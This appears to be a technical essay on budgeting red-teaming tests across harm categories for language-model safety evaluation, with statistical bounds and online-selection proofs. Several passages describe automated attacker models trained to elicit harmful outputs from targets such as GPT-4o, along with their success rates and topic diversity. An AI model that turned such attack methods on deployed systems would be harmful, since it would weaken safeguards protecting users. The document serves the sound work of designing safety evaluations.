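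A test set can also be even across sub-categories but uneven across the broader areas that contain them. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) presents FinRedTeamBench, a set of 989 prompts about financial misconduct. Its 34 sub-categories have between 28 and 31 prompts each, but the seven areas they belong to differ widely in size. Fraud has 13 sub-categories and 379 prompts, while discrimination in lending has two sub-categories and 59 prompts. An equal split over the seven areas would give each about 141. Neither split is wrong, but the evaluator should choose the level deliberately, because when the budget is split evenly across sub-categories, dividing an area into more of them increases its share.

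Written tests can fill gaps that a pool of recorded behaviour leaves. *StepSafe* (2026) describes a training set of unsafe runs by AI agents. Red-teaming added 512 runs to the set, concentrated on faults that the recorded agents rarely committed. The share of reporting faults grew 7.9 times, and the share of failures to respond properly to incidents grew 3.2 times. But written tests fill a gap only if someone writes them for that category, and environmental harm stayed essentially uncovered.

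### What a clean result proves

The number of tests in a category limits what the evaluator can conclude when all of them pass. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

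The approximation works well once n is above about 30. The table gives the exact formula's results for the test sets above and for the running example.

| Test set and level | Tests per category | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024, 314 risks | about 18 | 15% |
| FinRedTeamBench, 34 sub-categories | 28–31 | 9–10% |
| FinRedTeamBench, seven areas | 59–379 | 5.0–0.8% |
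| Running example, 12 categories | 100 | 3.0% |
| AILuminate, 12 hazards | 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a model passes every prompt for one of AIR-Bench's 314 risks, its true failure rate on that risk could therefore still be as high as one in seven. The real limit may be even higher, because the prompts for a risk are rewordings of about six base prompts. If the three versions of a base prompt always passed or failed together, 18 prompts would amount to only six independent tests, and the limit would be 39%. AIR-Bench is much more informative about its broader categories, which combine the prompts for several risks.

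The figures in the table also apply to each category separately. To claim with 95% confidence that all 12 categories are below some rate, the evaluator can allow each category only a twelfth of the 5% risk of error. With 100 clean tests per category, this raises the limit from 3.0% to 5.3%.

MLCommons gives its top grade, "Excellent", to systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses. On the official set of 12,000 prompts, that allows 11 failures. If all 11 concerned the same hazard, its failure rate would be 1.1%, so it matters that MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard. Even 1,000 clean responses are too few to establish a rate below 0.1% for a single hazard, which would take 2,995.

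The formula assumes the tests are a random sample of the requests the evaluator cares about, but written tests are limited to what their writers thought of. So a thousand clean responses to AILuminate's simulated users don't put a 0.3% upper limit on the failure rate against an expert attacker.

### More prompts or more repeats

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The evaluator can therefore use a category's 100 slots for 100 different prompts, for 20 prompts run five times each, or for something in between.

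Suppose the evaluator runs m prompts r times each. Let $q_i$ be the chance that prompt i produces a failure on any one run, $\tau^2$ the variance of $q_i$ across the prompts in the category, and v the average of $q_i(1-q_i)$, which measures the randomness between runs of the same prompt. The variance of the category's estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{v}{mr}$$

Running the same prompts more times shrinks only the second term, so for a fixed total of mr slots, the variance is lowest when r = 1 and every slot goes to a new prompt.

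For example, suppose one privacy prompt in ten fails on half its runs and the rest never fail, so the category's failure rate is 5%. With 100 prompts run once each, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the chance of seeing at least one failure is 99%. With 20 prompts run five times each, the standard error is 3.7 points and the chance of seeing at least one failure is 87%.

Repeats make more sense when new prompts are expensive. If writing and checking a prompt costs w times as much as running it and reviewing the response, the best number of runs per prompt is $\sqrt{wv/\tau^2}$, which is about three in the example when w = 10. Repeats are also useful when the supply of prompts runs out. An evaluator who has 100 slots for discrimination in lending but only FinRedTeamBench's 59 prompts to fill them could run 41 of the prompts a second time.

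Running each prompt only once or a few times can still miss failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran five prompts from each of 18 AIR-Bench categories on four models, including GPT-4o and the small open model Gemma 3N. With three runs per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. Broadwater then ran the same 90 prompts 100 times each. For every model, fewer prompts passed every run, and failures appeared in categories where three runs had found none.

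After 20 to 50 runs of a prompt, further runs added little precision. Broadwater also warns that repeated responses may not be fully independent, which would make the usual error margins too narrow. The study's main limitation for comparing categories is that each has only five prompts. Five hundred clean responses would give strong evidence about those five prompts but very little about the rest of the category. The method is better for estimating how often a known dangerous request succeeds than for finding new ones.

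A mixed plan can be best when the evaluator wants a precise score on a fixed list of tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget for 1,100 of those 4,400 runs. Their main design runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If every task's five runs agreed, one run per task would give the exact score, but the evaluator couldn't tell from single runs whether they agreed. The second runs show how often outcomes differ on the same task, and when they rarely do, Cheng and colleagues can prove a narrower confidence interval.

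They replayed recorded results from 16 model configurations on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. For 15 of the 16, the intervals were narrower on average than with uniform random sampling, and the median reduction was 30.6%. In the same proportions, an evaluator with a fixed list of 80 privacy prompts would run each once and use the remaining 20 slots for second runs. However, these intervals describe the score on that list. For a claim about privacy requests in general, it would be more useful to fill those 20 slots with new prompts.

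### Generators that return to the same topics

An evaluator who can choose the category of every test can still get uneven coverage by leaving that choice to someone else or to a model. Automated red-teaming often leaves it to an attacking model trained to produce whatever prompts succeed. Once the attacker finds a topic that works, it can reliably earn reward by producing variations on it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes many automated attacks as strong but narrow, because they search for a single kind of attack.

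Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, measured how narrow such attackers become. Against GPT-4o, an attacker trained with RFT wrote mostly about hackers, and one trained with CALM, which rewards unfamiliar wording, wrote mostly about assassins. Measures based on words or sentences did not detect the repeated topics because the wording varied a good deal from prompt to prompt.

Ding and colleagues therefore compare topics. They feed each prompt and its response to Llama Guard, a small model trained to recognise kinds of harmful content, and take the list of numbers, or embedding, with which it represents the pair. The topic diversity of pair i is

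$$D_i = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding, $N_k(i)$ is the set of the k most similar other pairs, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A value near zero means that the attacker has produced several other attacks on nearly the same topic.

The paper's own method, RedTopic, rewards topic diversity as well as success, and starts each attack from an everyday situation taken from Reddit. Against GPT-4o, CALM succeeded in 83% of its attempts with an average topic diversity of 0.011, while RedTopic succeeded in 24% with a diversity of 0.139. Their sentence diversity was much closer, at 0.46 for CALM and 0.52 for RedTopic.

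Ding and colleagues measure success and variety together by adding up the topic diversity of all successful attacks and dividing by the number of attempts. RedTopic's score was on average about 50% higher than that of the best earlier methods across seven target models, though it led by only 5% on DeepSeek-R1. The score adds up distances between topics and doesn't count vulnerabilities, so Ding and colleagues go too far when they interpret the 50% as additional distinct vulnerabilities found within the same budget.

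They also sorted the successful attacks into the 12 MLCommons hazards. Entropy, which is highest when every category has an equal share, was 21% higher for RedTopic than for the other trained attackers. Some older collections of fixed prompts were even more evenly spread, but those prompts rarely succeeded.

Increasing the variety of tests lowers the success rate. Adding the topic reward to CALM raised its diversity from 0.011 to 0.036 and cut its success rate from 83% to 52%. When Ding and colleagues gave RedTopic's attacker the names of broad hazards instead of everyday situations, diversity doubled but success fell from 24% to 7%. An evaluator who wants even coverage can avoid part of this trade-off by assigning a category to each attempt and stopping when the category has its 100 tests. Every category will then have the same number of tests, even though their success rates will differ.

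Fixed counts don't prevent repetition within a category, since 100 stories about hackers would fill the quota for nonviolent crime. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) uses 120 scenarios in each of its risk domains and checks them for repetition. The average similarity between the scenarios in a domain must stay below 0.7, on a scale where identical texts score 1, and each type of attack must make up 15% to 25% of the domain's scenarios.

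### Instructions, languages and expertise

The instructions that red-teamers receive also affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. Some named no particular harm, while others gave a detailed list.

They then ran an experiment with AI attackers, using instructions from five real exercises with human testers. They rewrote each set of instructions to name one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, or harm to a person's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacking model used each version to write 100 attacks and launched them at five open models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

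Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a subtype and 17.3% when they named a specific harm. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%, but attacks for psychological harm succeeded most often with the most specific instructions. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by a factor of 1.31.

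Instructions with examples did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions that defined the harm did worse than those that did not (15.1% against 18.7%). These two comparisons are weaker evidence because each of the five original exercises either had examples or did not, so other differences between the exercises could explain the gap.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, since it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how they were spread over harms the instructions left open. It also involved no human testers, who might react differently to the same wording. For an evaluator who gives each category the same number of tests, the main lesson is that 100 tests written under vague instructions and 100 written under detailed ones may not be equally hard for the model.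 Failure rates are easier to compare if the instructions for every category have the same length and structure and are published with the results.

The list of categories can leave out whole groups of users. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets. Some wrote their prompts from scratch; others repurposed existing datasets or collected real conversations. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook who uses the model and in what setting. Reusing a dataset carries these omissions into the next evaluation.

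*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that the standard benchmarks are in English and come from teams in a few jurisdictions. It uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test's writers had in mind and the people who use the system. A table with 100 tests in every harm category doesn't show this gap. An evaluator can show it by treating each combination of harm and language as a category, but with a fixed budget, every added language leaves fewer tests for each combination.

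Some categories also need test writers who are hard to find. Dimino and colleagues had financial experts write the first prompts for each part of FinRedTeamBench, then expanded them with help from a language model. They tested nine open models of up to 72 billion parameters, which gave harmful answers to between 53% and 92% of the prompts on the first attempt. They conclude that models often refuse openly violent requests but comply with financial ones that sound professional. A generalist might not think of such requests or notice what is wrong with the answers. If the only available expert can write 30 tests before the deadline, the category gets only 30 expert-written tests, however much budget remains. A language model can add variations, but closely related prompts provide less evidence than independent ones.

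Unequal costs lower the coverage of every category. If a test in category k costs $c_k$ and the evaluator has a sum of money B instead of a number of slots, the highest equal coverage is

$$t = \frac{B}{\sum_k c_k}$$

At $5 per review, the running example's $6,000 budget covers 100 tests in each of the 12 categories. If tests about indiscriminate weapons need a specialist and cost $50 each, the same budget covers 57 tests per category, and weapons take almost half of the money. Keeping 100 tests in every category would cost $10,500. Knowing all the tests in advance would not help, because the prices would be the same. However, the evaluator can calculate the shortfall before testing starts and decide whether to raise the budget or accept fewer tests on weapons.

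## Why no policy can cover a worst-case stream evenly

An evaluator who writes tests or draws them from a pool can work out beforehand how many each category will get. This is impossible with a stream, because the best use of a slot depends on items that have not arrived yet. Hu and colleagues prove that, whatever policy the evaluator follows, there are streams on which the least-covered category gets less than half the coverage it could have had if the evaluator had known the whole stream in advance. Two short proofs establish limits of this kind and are the easiest way to see what the bounds depend on.

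### The model

As before, the evaluator permanently accepts or rejects each item on arrival, and an item may carry several of the d labels. The evaluator may accept at most K items on every run, not just on average. It may make choices at random, and its score is the expected coverage of the least-covered category. It can do unlimited computation between items.

An imaginary opponent, the adversary, chooses the whole stream before the first item arrives. The adversary knows the evaluator's policy, including the probability of every random choice, but can't react to the outcomes of those choices. An adversary who could react would do at least as much harm, so the bounds cover that case too. The benchmark is again the hindsight optimum.

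In both proofs, the adversary prepares several streams that begin with the same items but call for different early choices. An evaluator who has seen only the early items can't tell the streams apart, so any policy accepts those items with the same probabilities on every stream. Those probabilities must be wrong for at least one stream.

### A stream with a hidden category

Take a single slot first, K = 1. A category's expected coverage is then simply the chance that the accepted item carries its label.

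The stream has d + 1 items. Each of the first d items carries a single label, with one item for each category. The last item carries the label of every category except one, m. The stream has d versions, one for each choice of m, and they differ only in the last item.

If there are 12 categories and privacy is the missing one, the evaluator sees one item for each category, then a thirteenth item that combines every harm except privacy. Someone with hindsight would toss a fair coin to choose between the privacy item and the thirteenth, which gives each category an expected coverage of 1/2. Nobody can do better, because no item covers both privacy and another category, so the coverages of privacy and any other category add up to at most 1.

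Now take any policy, and let $p_k$ be the probability that it accepts the single-label item of category k. There is only one slot, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, and the smallest of the d probabilities is at most 1/d. Let m be the category with that smallest probability, and consider the stream whose last item lacks m. The last item can't help category m, and neither can the other single-label items. The expected coverage of m is therefore $p_m$, and

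$$\frac{\text{policy's max-min coverage}}{\text{hindsight optimum}}\ \le\ \frac{p_m}{1/2}\ \le\ \frac{1/d}{1/2}\ =\ \frac{2}{d}$$

For 12 categories this is 0.17. Waiting doesn't help, because an evaluator who rejects all the early items and takes the last one gives the hidden category nothing.

Knowing the number of categories or the length of the stream doesn't help the evaluator either, since both are the same in every version. Randomization helps, but only up to the bound. Without randomization, an evaluator with one slot accepts one item, which leaves at least one category at zero. A randomized evaluator can accept each single-label item with probability 1/d and reach exactly 2/d on these streams, so this construction can't yield a tighter bound.

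No adversary has to tailor the stream to the policy. If the missing category is drawn uniformly at random from the $d$ categories, its average coverage is $(p_1 + \dots + p_d)/d$, which is again at most $1/d$. A stream of this shape is still very contrived.

### A larger budget does not help

The one-slot proof extends to an evaluator with 1,200 slots because the adversary can copy every item 1,200 times. In the running example, the stream then opens with 14,400 single-label items, 1,200 in each category, and ends with 1,200 items that each carry 11 labels.

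With hindsight, the evaluator could cover every category 600 times by taking 600 privacy items and 600 of the 11-label items. A policy has to choose among the early items before it's clear which category the 11-label items will lack. It can accept at most 1,200 early items, so some category gets 100 or fewer on average, and the adversary leaves that category out of the 11-label items. The ratio is 100/600, the same 0.17 as before. In general, the policy's coverage is at most K/d and the best coverage in hindsight is K/2, so the ratio is at most 2/d for any budget K.

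The argument also works in the other direction, for any stream. Suppose a policy with K slots guaranteed a fraction ρ of the hindsight optimum. An evaluator with one slot could imagine K copies of each arriving item, calculate the average share the policy would accept, and accept the real item with that probability. The shares add up to at most 1, and a rounding method that Hu and colleagues describe lets the evaluator accept items with these probabilities without filling the slot twice. The one-slot evaluator would also guarantee ρ, so any limit on what one-slot policies can guarantee also applies to policies with any budget.

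Copying also removes a possible objection about averages. With one slot, the hindsight optimum of 1/2 is a probability, since no actual sample has half an item in every category. With 1,200 slots, a sample can have exactly 600 items in each category. If we judge the evaluator on the sample it obtains, the expected smallest count is no higher than the smallest expected count, which is at most 100. The bound of 0.17 therefore holds ex post as well as ex ante.

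On this stream, the neglected category can get 100 tests, its full share of an even split of 1,200 slots over 12 categories, and the policy still scores only 0.17. The rest of the gap comes from the 11-label items, which let a selection made in hindsight cover many categories at once. A score of 0.17 therefore does not mean "17 tests instead of 100". With 12,000 slots the ratio would be the same, but the neglected category could get 1,000 tests, which is plenty for many purposes.

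### Totals that are nearly right

The evaluator might know something about the stream as a whole. In the example, 1,200 privacy items arrive, while 2,400 arrive in each of the other 11 categories, because the late items add 1,200 to each of those. An evaluator who knew these totals would see that privacy was the category to prioritize.

The adversary can hide this difference by padding the early part. Suppose 120,000 single-label items of each category arrive before the 1,200 late ones, so the totals are 120,000 for privacy and 121,200 for each other category. An estimate of 120,600 for every category is then accurate to within 0.5% whichever category is missing from the late items, so it can't be used to identify that category. The rest of the proof doesn't change. The evaluator still accepts at most 1,200 early items, including 100 or fewer from some category, and a selection made in hindsight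 still includes 600 from every category.

If the estimates can be off by any fixed percentage, however small, the adversary can pad the early part of the stream until the totals look equal. The bound of 2/d therefore holds whether evaluators know nothing about the totals or know them almost exactly.

Hu and colleagues justify assuming known totals by arguing that many independent arrivals produce totals close to their expected values, which demographic statistics can supply. This is a good reason to expect accurate estimates, but on a worst-case stream the error has to be small compared with the budget, not just with the total. If Gray Swan's 8.5 million red-teaming conversations were spread evenly over 12 categories, an error of 0.5% in one category would be about 3,500 conversations, nearly three times the budget of 1,200 slots.

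### Exact totals

The second bound applies to an evaluator who knows every total exactly. The adversary must therefore build streams that have identical totals but require different early choices. This is possible because the totals show how often each label occurs, but not which labels occur together.

Nine categories, divided into three groups of three (A, B and C), are enough to show how. There is again one slot. The first three items each carry all three labels of one group. The adversary has picked one group to hide, say A. The next item carries all six labels from B and C. The last three items carry a single label each, one for each category in A.

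| Part of the stream | Items if group A is hidden | Times each category occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Early | one item with all labels of A, one with all of B, one with all of C | 1 |
| Late | one item with all labels of B and C; three single-label items for the categories of A | 1 |

Every category occurs exactly twice, once early and once late, and the same is true if B or C is the hidden group. Knowing the exact totals therefore doesn't help identify the hidden group.

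With hindsight, the evaluator would toss a fair coin between the early item for group A and the late item for groups B and C, which gives every category a coverage of 1/2. But when the early item arrives, the evaluator doesn't know that it is the last chance to cover all three of A's categories with a single slot.

For the general proof, let d be a square number, and divide the categories into √d groups of √d each. The proof has four steps.

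1. The early part is the same whichever group is hidden. The probabilities of accepting the √d early items add up to at most 1, so for some group that probability is at most 1/√d. The adversary hides this group.
2. In the late part, the only items that help the hidden group are its √d single-label items. The probabilities of accepting those also add up to at most 1, so at least one category in the group gets at most 1/√d from them.
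3. That category's expected coverage is at most 1/√d + 1/√d = 2/√d.
4. The hindsight optimum is at least 1/2, so the ratio is at most 4/√d.

Copying every item K times extends this bound to a budget of K, as before.

The competitive ratio can't exceed 1, so the upper bound of 4/√d restricts it only when there are more than 16 categories. For 12 categories the bound is 1.15, so it has no effect. For the 314 risks in AIR-Bench 2024, it is 0.23.

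One can get more out of the same streams by counting the slots more carefully. Steps 1 and 2 each allow the evaluator to use the whole budget, once on the early items and again on the late ones. If the evaluator accepts an early item with total probability p, only 1 − p is left for the late items, and the neglected category gets at most

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt d} + \frac{1-p}{\sqrt d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

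The ratio is then at most 2/√d. If d isn't a square, let r be the largest whole number with r² ≤ d. The adversary puts r² of the categories into r groups and adds the leftover labels to the large late item, which gives a bound of 2/r. This is at most 4/√d, because r is at least √d/2.

| Categories (d) | Totals unknown or inexact: 2/d | Exact totals, four-step proof: 4/√d | Exact totals, slots counted once: 2/r |
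|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.17 | 1.15 (no limit) | 0.67 |
| 112 | 0.018 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 314 | 0.006 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

For the 12 categories of the running example, exact totals therefore raise the limit from 0.17 to 0.67. All these figures are upper bounds, so they don't show how close an actual policy can come.

Looking at items in batches doesn't avoid the second bound. In the nine-category example, the three early items could arrive together in one batch and the four late items in another. Each batch would then contain every category exactly once, and the same proof would still apply.

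### The bounds in the April 2025 paper

For the case with known totals, Hu and colleagues prove in their April 2025 text that no policy beats order $1/d^{1/3}$. This is a weaker limit than the order 1/√d derived above, and the ratio between the two grows with the number of categories, d. When d increases 64-fold, the weaker limit falls to a quarter of its value and the stronger one to an eighth.

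Their proof also hides a group of categories, but in a more elaborate arrangement, with about $d^{1/3}$ possible streams and early items that carry at most about $d^{1/3}$ labels each. The evaluator knows the budget and the number of batches, and every batch contains each category exactly once. The proof ends with an explicit bound of $512/d^{1/3}$, which drops below 1 only when there are more than 134 million categories. The result therefore only describes how the limit behaves as the number of categories grows without end. It also leaves a gap, because the paper's best policy guarantees only about 1/√d, with a logarithmic loss. A limit of order 1/√d closes the gap apart from that loss.

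The April text has the same 2/d bound as above for unknown totals, but with a different stream. The budget is 2d, and the items arrive in batches of d identical items. Items in the first batch carry only label 1, those in the second carry labels 1 and 2, those in the third carry labels 1 to 3, and so on. After some batch k, d items arrive that carry all the remaining labels, and the stream ends. Label k has then appeared only in batch k.

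The evaluator doesn't know when the switch will come, so any of the d batches might be the one that matters. With 2d slots, the evaluator can accept two items per batch on average. An evaluator with hindsight would take all d items from batch k and all d from the next batch, which would cover every category with d items. The ratio is again 2/d, so for 12 categories the evaluator gets 2 items where one with hindsight would get 12.

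Here the evaluator doesn't know when a category will disappear, whereas in the stream of d + 1 items the evaluator doesn't know which category will. Both streams lead to the same limit, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular arrangement, though both still need items with very many labels.

### When each item counts for one category only

In the model so far, an accepted item counts towards all of its labels, but some test sets count each item under only one. AILuminate, for example, files each prompt under a single hazard even if it touches on several. Theorists study this variant as the online Santa Claus problem, in which Santa has to give each present to a single child as soon as it arrives and wants the least happy child to be as happy as possible. There is no budget limiting how many presents he can give away.

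Hajiaghayi, Panigrahi and colleagues (2022), in *Online Algorithms for the Santa Claus Problem*, prove that with n recipients and an adversarial stream, no policy has a competitive ratio above 1/n. Their stream begins with k items that every recipient values equally. Then, for each of n − 1 recipients, k items arrive that only that recipient can use. The remaining recipient can use only the first k items, but the policy can't tell which recipient this will be when it allocates them. The adversary can therefore choose a recipient who gets no more than k/n of them on average. A policy that knew the whole stream in advance would give this recipient all k.

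In the running example, suppose the stream has 1,200 prompts. The first 100 could be filed under any of the 12 harm categories, and the other 1,100 fit one category each, with 100 for every category except privacy. A policy with hindsight can give each category 100 prompts, but one without it may give privacy only about 8. The limit here is 1/12, half of the 2/12 in the first proof, because a policy with hindsight can give privacy all of the early flexible prompts. In the model of Hu and colleagues, a policy with hindsight has to divide the budget between the hidden category and the rest.

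The limit holds no matter how many items there are. Kawase and Sumita (2021) prove this in *Online Max-min Fair Allocation* with a similar stream. It starts with k items that everyone values, then has (n − 1)k items that are worthless to one randomly chosen recipient and valuable to all the others. The chosen recipient receives at most k/n in expectation, however large k is.

The guarantee can be much worse when there are few items. Kawase and Sumita score a policy by the expected value of the smallest share, which corresponds to ex post evenness. By this measure, a policy that doesn't use randomization can guarantee nothing. Suppose there are two recipients, Alice and Bob, and the first item is one that both can use. If the policy gives it to Alice, the next and last item is one that only Alice can use, so Bob ends with zero, although giving him the first item would have left each of them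 with one. Randomization raises the guarantee above zero, but over all streams, including short ones, it still shrinks roughly like 1 divided by n to a power proportional to n. The milder limit of 1/n applies when the hindsight optimum is large.

The rule that Santa can't take a present back is the part of this model that fits red-teaming worst. An evaluator who has filed a prompt under violent crime can usually move it to privacy by editing a spreadsheet. The rule applies to some extent only if the reviewer graded the response against one category's definition and would have to read it again to grade it for another.

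### The assumptions behind the proofs

In several respects, the proofs with a hidden category and a hidden group are generous to the evaluator. They grant correct labels on arrival, unlimited computing power and a known stream length, and in the second case exact totals. All categories count equally, so the bounds don't come from odd weights either. The proofs do need the following:

- Rejected items are gone. If the evaluator could return to the early items after seeing the late ones, they could simply make the hindsight choice. The right to drop accepted items and reuse their slots would be far less valuable, because by the time the evaluator learns which category was hidden, its best items have passed. Limits of the same order would still hold.
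- The budget can't grow. To match hindsight on the first stream without knowing the hidden category, the evaluator would have to accept 600 single-label items in every category, which takes 7,200 slots instead of 1,200.
- The early items contain no clue about the late ones. An evaluator with records of similar streams might know that privacy items tend to dry up, and could save more of them.
- The order is as bad as possible. The hidden category, or the items that cover it efficiently, must come before the evaluator can learn that they are scarce. If someone shuffled the first stream, 11-label items without a privacy label would turn up from the start.
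- Some items carry a great many labels. The late items in the first stream have d − 1 of them, or 11 in the running example. With one label per item, neither stream can exist.
- The standard is the hindsight optimum on the worst possible stream. A policy can have a competitive ratio of 0.17 and still come close to hindsight on every stream that an evaluator actually meets.

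## Selection policies for the worst case, and what they guarantee

When the category totals are unknown or inexact, no policy can guarantee more than 2/d of the hindsight optimum. A simple policy guarantees half of that, or 1/d. Before the stream starts, the evaluator picks one of the d categories at random, then accepts the first K items with that category's label and rejects everything else.

Let $N_k$ be the number of items of category k in the whole stream. The draw picks category k with probability 1/d, and the evaluator then collects either K of its items or all $N_k$, whichever is fewer. With hindsight, the evaluator could not cover category k more often than that either. For every category k,

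$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage of } k]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{d}\min(K, N_k)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{d}\,\text{OPT}$$

where OPT is the hindsight optimum. The policy's competitive ratio is therefore at least 1/d, or 0.083 for 12 categories, and the evaluator needs to know neither the totals nor the length of the stream.

On some streams, the random-category policy does no better than its worst-case guarantee. Suppose 1,200 single-label items arrive in each of the 12 categories, followed by 1,200 items that carry all 12 labels. With hindsight, the evaluator would take the last 1,200 items and cover every category 1,200 times. The policy fills its slots with single-label items before those arrive, so the expected coverage of each category is 100.

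Hu and colleagues use this policy to show that their 1/d bound is tight up to a constant. It is a terrible review plan, because it is even across categories only before the random draw, which then puts every test in one category. Reserving K/d slots for each category guarantees the same 1/d without a random draw.

### Turning probabilities into a sample

The evaluator can also get a mixed sample with the same expected coverage as the random-category policy by making a separate random choice for each item instead of drawing one category for the whole stream. Expected coverage depends only on each item's chance of acceptance, so it stays the same if every item keeps the chance it had under the random-category policy. The evaluator can calculate that chance when the item arrives. It is 1/d times the number of the item's labels that fewer than K earlier items carried. If each item has one label,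 the first 1,200 privacy items each have a chance of 1/12.

Deciding whether to accept each item by an independent coin toss could exceed the budget. *Online Dependent Rounding Schemes for Bipartite Matchings, with Applications* (Naor, Srinivasan and Wajc, 2023) describes two ways to link the choices so that every item keeps its exact probability and the selection never exceeds the budget. Both keep a running total of the probabilities, and the number of accepted items always equals that total, rounded up or down.

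The simpler method draws one random number between 0 and 1, say 0.4, and accepts an item whenever the running total of selection probabilities passes 0.4, 1.4, 2.4 and so on. This can produce very lopsided samples. Suppose 2,400 items alternate between privacy and violent crime, each with a selection probability of 1/2. The total passes a mark at every second item, so the sample contains either 1,200 privacy items and no violent-crime items or the reverse.

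The second method makes a new random choice for every item, with odds that depend on how many items it has already accepted. Suppose the running total is 7.3 and the next item has a probability of 0.2. If the method has accepted eight items, it rejects this one. If it has accepted seven, which happens 70% of the time, it accepts this one with probability 0.2/0.7, so the item's overall chance of being accepted is 0.2. On the alternating stream, this is equivalent to tossing a coin for each successive pair, so the sample has about 600 items in each category, with a standard deviation of 17.

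Naor and colleagues prove that the second method makes the choices negatively correlated, which keeps the count in each category at least as close to its average as independent tosses would. Applying this method to the random-category policy leaves the worst-case guarantee at 1/d, but on a long single-label stream it gives each of the 12 categories about 100 tests, with a standard deviation below 10.

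### A policy that uses exact totals

When the evaluator knows every category total exactly, Hu and colleagues give a policy with a guarantee of order 1/√d. It assigns each arriving item a fraction, then turns the fractions into decisions with the second rounding method. The version below treats all categories as equally important.

The policy needs an estimate of the hindsight optimum. The totals give a lower limit L, the smaller of K/d and the scarcest category's total, because the evaluator could reserve K/d slots for every category. They also give an upper limit, the smaller of K and the scarcest category's total, which is at most d times L. The policy tries the guesses L, 2L, 4L and so on, with enough guesses that one lies between half the optimum and the optimum. With 1,200 slots and plenty of items in all 12 categories, the guesses are 100, 200, 400 and 800.

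The policy runs a separate plan for each guess g. Let $r = \sqrt{g/L}$, and let W be the sum of r over all the guesses. The plan aims to cover each category g/W times, and it has two stages with a budget of rK/W each:

- The greedy stage accepts an item only while the item serves at least r categories that are still below the target. Plans with higher guesses are therefore more selective.
- The protection stage adds each category's coverage so far to the number of its items still to come, which the evaluator knows from the totals. When passing over an item would take this sum below the target, the stage accepts as much of the item as the category needs.

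The plan then halves what the two stages accept, so that together they use no more than one stage's budget. Finally, the policy adds up the fractions from all the plans, capping each item's total at 1. The plans' budgets add up to K, so the policy never exceeds the evaluator's budget.

### The policy on a stream with four categories

Suppose an evaluator has 100 slots. The first 100 items to arrive are labelled both nonviolent crime and privacy, the next 100 are labelled violent crime, and the last 100 are labelled hate. With hindsight, the evaluator would give a third of the slots to each group and cover every category 33.3 times. The totals give limits of 25 and 100, so the policy tries the guesses 25 and 50, and W is 2.41.

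| | Plan for guess 25 | Plan for guess 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Target for each category | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Budget for each stage | 41.4 | 58.6 |
| Categories an item must serve in the greedy stage | 1 | 2 |
| Nonviolent crime and privacy items | greedy stage takes the first 10.4 | greedy stage takes the first 20.7 |
| Violent-crime items | greedy stage takes the first 10.4 | protection stage takes the last 20.7 |
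| Hate items | greedy stage takes the first 10.4 | protection stage takes the last 20.7 |
| Coverage of each category after halving | 5.2 | 10.4 |

In the plan for guess 50, the greedy stage takes none of the violent-crime items because each serves only one category. The protection stage skips the first 79. Skipping the eightieth too would leave only 20, below the target of 20.7, so the stage takes 0.7 of that item and all of the last 20.

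Together the two plans cover each category 15.5 times on average, or 47% of the hindsight optimum, and use fewer than 47 of the 100 slots. The random-category policy does better here, with an expected coverage of 50 for nonviolent crime and privacy and 25 for the other two. The lower figure is 75% of the optimum.

The trace also shows why the policy needs accurate totals. If only 70 violent-crime items arrive instead of the expected 100, the protection stage never acts, because it depends on the eightieth item. Violent crime then gets only the 5.2 from the other plan, while the hindsight optimum is still 33.3.

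### Why every category reaches the target

The proof uses the plan whose guess g lies between half the hindsight optimum and the optimum itself. That plan's greedy stage either spends its whole budget or has some left.

Suppose the greedy stage uses all of its rK/W slots. Each slot serves at least r categories that are still below the target, so together the slots add at least r²K/W to the coverage of such categories. Bringing all d categories up to the target of g/W takes dg/W, which is at most r²K/W because g = r²L and L is at most K/d. The greedy stage therefore brings every category to the target.

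Suppose some of the greedy budget is left. Shrinking the hindsight selection by a factor of W leaves a selection that uses at most K/W slots and still covers every category at least g/W times. The greedy stage skipped an item in this selection only if the item covered fewer than r categories still below the target. The total shortfall across categories is therefore at most rK/W, which equals the protection budget. The protection stage never gives a category more than it lacks, so this budget is enough to bring every category to the target.

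Halving the fractions costs a factor of 2, and the guess may be only half the optimum, which costs another. The result is

$$\frac{\text{policy's max-min coverage}}{\text{OPT}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{4W}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{4(2+\sqrt2)\sqrt d}$$

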